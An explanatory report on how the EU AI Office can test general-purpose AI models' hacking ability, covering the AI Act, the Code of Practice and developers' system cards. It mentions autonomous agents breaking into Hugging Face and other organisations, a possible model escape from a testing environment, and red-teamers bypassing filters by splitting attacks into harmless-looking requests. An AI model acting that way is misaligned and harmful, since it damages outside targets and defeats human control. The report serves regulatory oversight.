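# Independent testing of AI models' hacking ability by the EU AI Office

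## The AI Office, its rules and the hacking ability of AI models

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Developers of these models have had legal duties in the EU since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate breaches or issue fines for them. The Office has enforced the rules since 2 August 2026, with advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

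The AI Office's new powers under the European Commission's *Article 92* include obtaining access to a model and testing it. Before that, the Office had to rely on what developers chose to show it. It is uncertain whether the Office can use this power well, especially to test a model's ability to break into computer systems. Such tests require rare skills, purpose-built networks and a lot of computing power, and the Office's AI safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

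### Which models fall under the strictest rules

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on those models. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

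*Article 51* of the AI Act gives two routes into this category. A model may have "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission reads as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission may designate it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Because capability is hard to establish in advance, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The Commission's 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, estimates that training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros.

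The threshold is useful because a developer plans its computing well ahead, so it knows the figure before the model exists. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. But the figure is a poor guide to hacking ability. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ widely in what they learned about software, and a smaller model with specialised training might be dangerous even though it falls below the threshold.

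The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules in the Code of Practice, the voluntary rulebook that accompanies the Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the heavier duties. In a statement reprinted in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the number, consider thresholds based on capability, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still uses 10^25. If the AI Office wants to test models itself, a few hundred would be far more work than a dozen.

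What these developers owe is set down in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which carries the legal text:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make the model do harmful things.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development.
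- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model, and the machines it runs on, against intruders.

The duty of protection covers attacks on the model, not attacks that someone carries out with it, although the word "cybersecurity" is used for both. A developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties wherever it is based, whether in the United States or France. Developers that publish a model openly, for anyone to download, are not exempt at this level.

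### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves nearly all practical questions open, including which tests a developer should run, for how long, and what results should cause concern. The Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Soares reported in July 2026 that Meta had not signed at all. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Code's objectives, in Zacherl's unofficial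 edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing description of how it manages risk. For each new model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, partly by testing the model, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. Before the model reaches the market, the signatory reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report.

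That process must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; harmful manipulation; and "cyber offence". The Code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, either because a model lets less skilled people mount them or because it makes skilled attackers much more effective.

The Code sets no common threshold for when a model is too good at hacking. Signatories follow the same procedure, but each defines and justifies its own "systemic risk tiers" and criteria for what is acceptable, so "acceptable" can mean different things in different Model Reports. This approach is defensible because nobody agrees on the right threshold.

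### Capability, safeguards and harm

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, either alone or by helping a person. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes two skills within it. The first is finding a flaw, such as a program mishandling an input of unexpected length. The second is exploit development, which means working out the precise input that uses the flaw to crash the program or run the attacker's own code. An attack needs both skills, and usually several exploits in a row, because a single flaw rarely gives access to a whole network. The Code's definition also includes running an operation against a live target and scaling up attacks.

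All of these skills can also be used for defence. A company must find the flaws in its software before it can repair them, and a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw matters. A high score on a hacking test therefore also measures how useful the model could be to defenders.

Readers can easily confuse what a model can do, what it does for users once safeguards are on, and what real-world harm results.

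Capability is the most that a model can do when nothing restricts it. Safeguards are the training, filters and access limits that stop users from getting harmful help, and they can hide a great deal of capability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the American company, which develops the Claude models, began offering qualifying security professionals its most capable models with "reduced blocking classifiers", meaning weaker versions of the programs that screen out dangerous requests. A vetted professional and an ordinary customer may be using the same model but get different help with hacking, so someone who tested only the ordinary product could easily underestimate the model's capability. Safeguards can also fail, or disappear when a thief copies the model, which is why the Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a separate source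 of risk.

Harm also depends on factors outside the model, and the Code lists the number and motivation of attackers, the balance between offence and defence, and the weakness of the systems under attack. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and found it stronger than any earlier model but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. This finding is more reassuring for a bank with a good security team than for a small hospital with old software.

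To measure a model's hacking ability, testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible. To measure the safeguards, they need the version that customers get and people who are good at getting round filters. They cannot measure harm in a laboratory and can only estimate it from test results and from what security agencies know about attackers and their targets. If a developer reports "low cyber risk", the AI Office would want to know whether the model is weak or its filters are strong.

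### Accepting the report or running the test

Suppose a developer states in its Framework that a model becomes dangerous once it can break into a defended company network from start to finish without human help. The developer gives its new model fifty attempts at a simulated network. All fail, and the Model Report places the model below the threshold. The AI Office can accept that report, or it can obtain the model and test it on a simulated network of its own. Suppose the model succeeds in three of the Office's fifty attempts because the testers let it work for longer. The developer did not lie, but the Office now knows that the developer's conclusion depended on a time limit, which the Office could hardly have learned from the conclusion alone.

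A developer that tests its own model and reports the result is doing a self-assessment. In an independent evaluation, a regulator or another body outside the developer's control designs, runs and reports the tests. The Code already goes some way towards independent evaluation by asking signatories to use qualified external evaluators as well as doing their own tests, unless the model is no riskier than one already found acceptable or the company has searched for an evaluator and found none.

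One objection to relying on self-assessment is conflict of interest, since the company that stands to earn money from a release also writes the criterion, chooses the test and marks the result. Even if every developer were scrupulous, their results would still be hard to compare. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody obliges them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. The argument applies to some extent to regulators too, since a government tester must also decide when to stop. A regulator's testing makes models comparable only if the regulator gives every developer's model the same test.

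There are also reasons to rely on the developer's own tests. The developer knows its model best, already has the tools and can test during training, long before outsiders see the model. A second round of testing takes up scarce specialists and computing time. It is also slow. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and a new model may appear before the last one has been properly examined. The Act also generally puts reports before testing, since the Office may test a model for compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient. However, the Office may also test to investigate systemic risks.

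Other bodies have experience the AI Office could draw on. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has followed the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, but it cannot compel access to them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government under agreements with developers. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is separate from the AI Office. It is preparing a platform on which European organisations can try out AI for cyber defence. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps that platform apart from the testing of models for compliance with the AI Act.

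### Why hacking became the test case in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, were given access so that they could look for flaws in their own products before attackers could. Some six weeks later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn the complex flaws it found into the building blocks of exploits and join those blocks into a complete attack.

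In this self-assessment, Anthropic judged its own model to be dangerous. Outsiders had reason not to simply believe it, because a claim that a product is too powerful to release is also good advertising. Outside evidence did support Anthropic's main claim. The AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found a significant improvement in multi-step attack simulations, and Epoch AI, working from public evidence, judged the model a major advance in exploit development.

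For European officials, the episode also meant that a private company in another country had decided how dangerous the model was and who could use it. In July the European Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine the availability of such models, and noted that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It plans to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027, and that capacity must cover cybersecurity.

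Testers can also assess hacking more directly than other large-scale risks. They can let a model attack a simulated network from beginning to end and see whether it gets in, without harming anyone. The equivalent test for biological risk, letting a model help make a pathogen and seeing whether the pathogen spreads, would be irresponsible.

In July, an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. Soares described it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. It happened days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had called for early use of those powers, suggested that the Office could start with cyber risk, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss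 of control merely because there had been no visible warning of them.

By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One difficulty is whether it covers a model that escapes from a developer's testing environment. The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development.

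## What developers test and report themselves

The AI Office first learns about a new model's hacking ability from the company that built it. A signatory of the Code of Practice makes many choices while preparing its Model Report, and some can change the model's risk level.

### From the risk to the Model Report

The procedure starts while the developer is still building the model. During training, the developer runs quick checks, such as automated tests, at points it has chosen and justified in its Safety and Security Framework. According to the text of the Code on the Future of Life Institute's website, a signatory must confirm this Framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

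Developers use their own judgement when they write scenarios of how a model might contribute to a large cyberattack. A company that imagines a lone beginner using ransomware will test different things from one that imagines a professional team attacking a power grid.

The developer then sets its risk tiers. For cyber offence, the tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The developer must also add a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model's ability or users get round the safeguards. The Code does not fix the size of that margin.

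The tests must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended exploration, in which testers look for abilities that nobody predicted. The developer uses the results and other information to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate as a probability range with a sum in euros, or as a word such as "moderate". This freedom is understandable because nobody can calculate the probability of a cyberattack precisely, but it makes different developers' estimates hard to compare.

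The developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the chapter contains no step at which the AI Office approves a release. As long as the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer may send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release but need not contain the detailed test results. The Office may therefore first see those results three weeks after customers start using the model. Developers must update the report whenever they have reason to think their original justification no longer holds and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for their most capable models.

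For cyber offence, the full report must contain:

- the estimated risk, and a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model at its full ability;
- all test results that matter for understanding the risk, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to bring out the model's ability;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
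- the reasons for releasing the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why the developer used none.

The random samples are probably the most useful item for a sceptical official. A score of 20 percent on a hacking test may mean that the model was weak, or that a software fault ended most attempts after a minute. The official can often tell which by reading a record of what the model typed.

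The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish the samples or their plans for developing the model over the next six months, both of which the AI Office receives. They may redact the AI Office's copy only where their country's national security law requires it.

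### Choices in two system cards

Outsiders can still see many of the developers' choices in system cards, the public documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic published one on 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

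A model may refuse a test question because it cannot answer or because it was trained to decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts refusals as successes in tests of whether a model could help novices with known biological and chemical threats, which raises the scores and makes a finding of danger more likely. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's warning level for that test was 80 percent, so Astra crossed it only because refusals were counted this way. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but points out that it is a decision about whether to risk overstating the model's ability or missing some of it. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra's knowledge of biology, left refused questions out of its calculation.

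The cyber section of OpenAI's card mentions no such adjustment. If Astra refused some hacking tasks and OpenAI counted the refusals as failures, the scores understate what Astra can do. Refusals cannot have lowered its scores on tests where it got full marks, but they might have on Sandbox Bench, where it succeeded on 10 of 22 targets. In this internal test, the model tries to exploit the kind of software that confines AI agents.

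Scoring rules can matter even more. Both companies used ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model can earn up to 16 points for each flaw, starting with reaching the faulty code and ending with running code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt ended with the attacker's code running. Astra scored 100 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports averages and totals over all attempts in its text. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 points per uninterrupted attempt and completed the attack in 222 of 410 runs, or 54 percent. In half of those runs, the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it gave up early.

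Counting the best of five attempts gives a higher score than averaging them. Both methods are valid, because attackers who can try as often as they like care about their best attempt, while an average better shows how reliable the model is. But scores of 100 percent and 54 percent don't show which model is the better hacker if one is a best-of-five score and the other is an average.

OpenAI also warned that its own score may be too high, because Astra might have encountered these older flaws in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw being tested but got in by using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

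On ExploitGym, a test with 869 known flaws, a model succeeds only if it breaks in through the flaw that the testers intended. This rule lowers the score because breaking in through another flaw does not count. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, the model being tested, judge which flaw it had used. Experts had checked the judging method against examples, but Anthropic's card does not give enough information to tell whether the model judged leniently, which would raise its score, or strictly, which would lower it. Both companies also set limits that can only lower a score. Anthropic gave its model two or six hours for each task, whereas OpenAI set no time limit but capped the amount of text its model could produce.

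Other design choices make a test easier than a real attack. In a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The model would therefore succeed less often at taking over an ordinary user's machine.

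Anthropic ran all these tests on Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off and published no hacking scores for Fable 5.1, the version most people use. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a risky request, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The filters reacted consistently in every hacking test, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

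This conclusion greatly lowers the assessed risk of the public product, but it holds only as long as the filters work. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms Anthropic hired to attack the filters, spent about 74 hours trying and reported 11 possible breaches. In ten of these, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked harmless. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic played these down because it expects weaker models to achieve comparable results without Fable's help. That may well be true, but the card reports no test of it. It would have been easy to give the weaker model the same tasks alone and count how many it solved.

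### Where each company draws the line

OpenAI decided that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, which ranks above "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Two days earlier, Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers. The companies use different thresholds, so these ratings don't show that Astra is the more dangerous model.

Under OpenAI's threshold, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

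Anthropic's tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains separate and voluntary, according to Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself, "with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence".

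Under OpenAI's rules, a model can be Critical for its skill at writing exploits alone, while Anthropic's Tier 2 also requires a complete operation. A model that breaks into well-defended browsers unaided but cannot then navigate a company network could be Critical under OpenAI's rules and remain in Tier 1 under Anthropic's.

Part of OpenAI's threshold is fairly easy for an outsider to check, because they can run an exploit to see whether it works. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, with up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it broke into the official release. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has withheld the product names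 while users may still be running unpatched versions, but a regulator with access to the model could run the same kind of test on products it chose.

The words "many" and "hardened" are harder to check. OpenAI's experts describe successes against two products. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI decided that this evidence was enough to classify Astra above "High", but another company could have kept it at "High" on the same results without saying anything false.

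Anthropic's threshold for Tier 2 is harder to check from outside. An evaluator could watch whether a model completes an attack on a simulated network without help. But "adaptive persistence" presumably means keeping a foothold while defenders try to remove the intruder, so a test of it would need defenders, and experts could disagree about what counts as "novel". The four capability tests Anthropic published results for all measure finding flaws or writing exploits. None includes a network to cross or a defender to evade, so even full marks on all four wouldn't show whether a model belonged in Tier 2. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "is getting closer to Tier 2" and that it has "yet to see novel offensive capability", and readers have to take its word for both. This favors the lower classification, at least until someone runs a test that could show the model belongs in Tier 2.

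Despite the low tier, Anthropic added filters against offensive use because the model had performed so strongly. The tier is therefore a poor guide to both the model's capability and its safeguards.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists it among twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Outsiders may find it hard to check any of the twelve.

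### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Working at SaferAI, they adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, the researchers gave a score, supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

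Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
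| Organising responsibility | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Most companies also did not commit to drastic steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" instead. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

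These marks need some caution. The researchers graded what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were. Scoring also involved judgement. Low marks against aviation and nuclear power standards are unsurprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. The gap between 18 and 54 percent is more informative, because it compares companies with what their competitors already do.

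The Code of Practice should help with some of this, because it requires measurable tiers and clear responsibilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". But developers still choose what to measure, and Anthropic's Tier 2 shows how much discretion this gives them.

California relies even more heavily on developers' own statements. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish details of how they try to prevent public safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Anthropic has praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement their safety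 measures. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. More precise promises make it easier to prove that a company broke them, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

### The case for letting developers test

Despite all this, there are good reasons to keep developers' own tests at the centre of the system. The most important is that they can give early warning. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. By its own account, OpenAI then tightened access to the model, encrypted copies of it and paused work that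 did not meet the new security rules. A regulator that received the model on release day could have done none of this. Early warning matters all the more because a model can do damage inside the company developing it, as the Hugging Face break-in in July showed.

Developers also have more computing power and know their models better. Running up to 64 helper agents for 41 hours on a single browser would be expensive for an outsider, and few outsiders have the staff to supervise them. OpenAI's researchers could read the record of Astra's attempts closely enough to notice that it had remembered a different flaw. They also found that the public grading program for another hacking test, SEC-bench Pro, was poor at identifying which flaw a model had exploited. They improved the grading and told the test's maintainers. A government tester who used the original program would have got worse numbers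 and might not have known it.

Developers do not always choose the answer that suits them. OpenAI put its own model in a category that required stronger protections, even before it allowed wider use inside the company. The label "Critical" may also be advertising, but it sets the company back when it leads the company to suspend its own training runs.

Finally, the legal risk of lying is a strong reason to believe the numbers in a Model Report. In the EU, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and results for at least ten years after a model's release, and the AI Office can ask for them. A company that invented a score would also have to falsify those records and risk an employee reporting it.

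A developer's truthfulness is a stronger reason to accept its reported results than the conclusions it draws from them. OpenAI reported Astra's best score from five attempts, while Anthropic reported Mythos 5.1's average score. Each company could truthfully have reported the other measure instead. An official can ask for the individual runs and recalculate the score to see how much such choices matter, but not for a test that the developer never ran, such as an attack on a defended network.

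## The legal steps from a request for information to a test and a fine

If a developer never tested its model against a defended network, the AI Office needs access to the model to find out how it would perform against one. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act govern how the Office gets that access and what may follow, and a Commission regulation of July 2026 sets out the details. The Office can skip several steps in this process, and the Commission can fine a company without anyone testing its model.

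### Asking before testing

The process normally starts with a letter from the Commission, which can ask a developer under Article 91 for the documentation the Act requires developers to keep and for any other information needed to check compliance. The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a developer has already tested its model's hacking ability, the Office could ask for the record of every attempt, the time limits and the instructions given to the model. Article 91 mentions no duty to run new tests.

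Before it sends such a letter or asks for access to a model, the Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists internal testing and safeguards among the subjects. The dialogue could save both sides trouble, since officials who don't know how a developer's systems work may well ask for the wrong kind of access. It also gives a reluctant developer a chance to delay.

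The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. Every member state has a seat on the Board, but the Board has no veto. Its ordinary meetings are months apart. It met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so the Office could presumably consult the members in writing within days.

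### Two grounds for a test

Under Article 92, the Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 "is insufficient". It may also evaluate models in the systemic-risk category to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without having to meet that condition.

A compliance check therefore starts with what the developer reports about itself. The more fully a company answers, the harder it is for the Office to justify a test. The Act does not define "insufficient", so a company could argue in court that several hundred pages of results were enough. If those results included no tests against a defended network, the Office could call the information insufficient. It could also conclude that the developer had broken its duty to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and it would hardly need its own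 test to prove that breach.

An investigation of systemic risk suits hacking ability much better. The Code of Practice already lists cyber offence as a systemic risk, so the Office could easily explain why it wanted to test for it. After consulting the Board, it could request access on the day a model went on sale, before reading any results in the Model Report. The developer could still challenge the request in the EU courts as disproportionate.

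Article 92 singles out one trigger for such an investigation, a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. Under Article 90, the Panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts and give the Panel's reasons. After informing the Board, the Commission may then use its powers, but it doesn't have to. It can also investigate without an alert.

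In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its own powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it announced the Panel's members only on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

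### What the Office can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an API, which other programs use to send requests to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is open to dispute, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarifies much of what it covers. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

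Under this regulation, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. It can also ask for access to the machines that host the model and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. Access may include every level that the developer gives its own employees, which is important because testers who can only send questions to the public product may miss much of what a model can do. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Office would struggle to justify demanding the weights just to check whether a filter blocks requests for ransomware.

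The decision requesting access must set a deadline and specify the technical means. It may also set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the connection, which affect how long a test takes. For example, if the Office wants to give a model fifty ten-hour attempts at a simulated network, and the developer's connection allows only one attempt at a time, the test takes about three weeks. Developers must also keep the access free of constraints that "materially impede" a proper evaluation. In a test of capability, a filter that refuses hacking requests would surely be such a constraint.

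The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed this power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. A developer could also use the logs to train its next model on the Office's tasks, which would make those tasks useless for comparison.

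But developers also use logs to notice intruders, and Article 55 requires them to protect their models. Going without logs is especially risky during hacking tests, since the Hugging Face break-in began during one. The Office can reduce this problem by keeping its own logs, which it would need anyway to defend its results.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols.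 The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if independence or security is in serious doubt.

### From the draft to the final text

Uuk supported the broad access offered in the Commission's draft of 12 March 2026 and asked for changes, mostly to make the rules tougher. The Commission met some of these requests in the final text.

| What the Future of Life Institute asked for | What the final regulation contains |
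|---|---|
| Experts publicly declare three years of interests | Experts must declare their interests; the regulation sets no three-year period |
| The Commission must dismiss experts who lose their independence | The Commission may dismiss them |
| Experts take no job with a developer for 12 months afterwards | No such rule |
| Explicit access to versions with and without safeguards | No explicit mention, but access up to the level of employees |
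| Longer evaluations for riskier models | No rule on how long an evaluation lasts |
| Emergency measures also after proceedings open | Emergency measures only before they open |
| Published summaries of evaluation results | No duty to publish |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a developer | No explicit protection of their identity |
| A legal basis for repeated fines until a company complies | A mention of such payments, but no grounds, procedure or maximum |

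The Office has no explicit right to test a version of a model without safeguards, but for hacking tests this probably matters less than it seems. Developers give their own staff such versions to test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, so the Office can ask for the same access. The Office also has no duty to publish its results, which may do more harm. If it found that a model was much better at hacking than its developer had reported, it could keep the finding to itself, and outsiders couldn't judge the quality of its testing.

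Uuk proposed letting people move straight from a developer into an evaluator's job until August 2028, because so few others have the skills. Stricter rules would apply after that. This seems sensible for hacking tests, although evaluators who may soon want their old jobs back have a reason to judge the developer leniently. The proposed 12-month ban on returning to a developer was meant to address this, but the Commission did not adopt it.

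Developers have grounds to object to outside experts handling their models' weights, which are among the most valuable things a company like OpenAI owns. Each additional place where someone handles the weights is another place to steal them from. The regulation requires the Commission to check experts' security before appointing them, but doesn't specify how strong that security must be. The Office could avoid much of the risk by testing models on the developer's own machines, which the regulation also permits.

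### From a test result to a fine

Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation measures if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The evaluation might show, for example, that a model can break into a defended network and that its safeguards are weak. The Commission cannot make such a request based on a worrying Model Report alone, because the law requires the Office or its experts to test the model first.

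The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before this much harsher step, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate. On 11 September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned all three as options "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer can try to avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

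Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that comes to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that, intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the relevant provisions of the Act;
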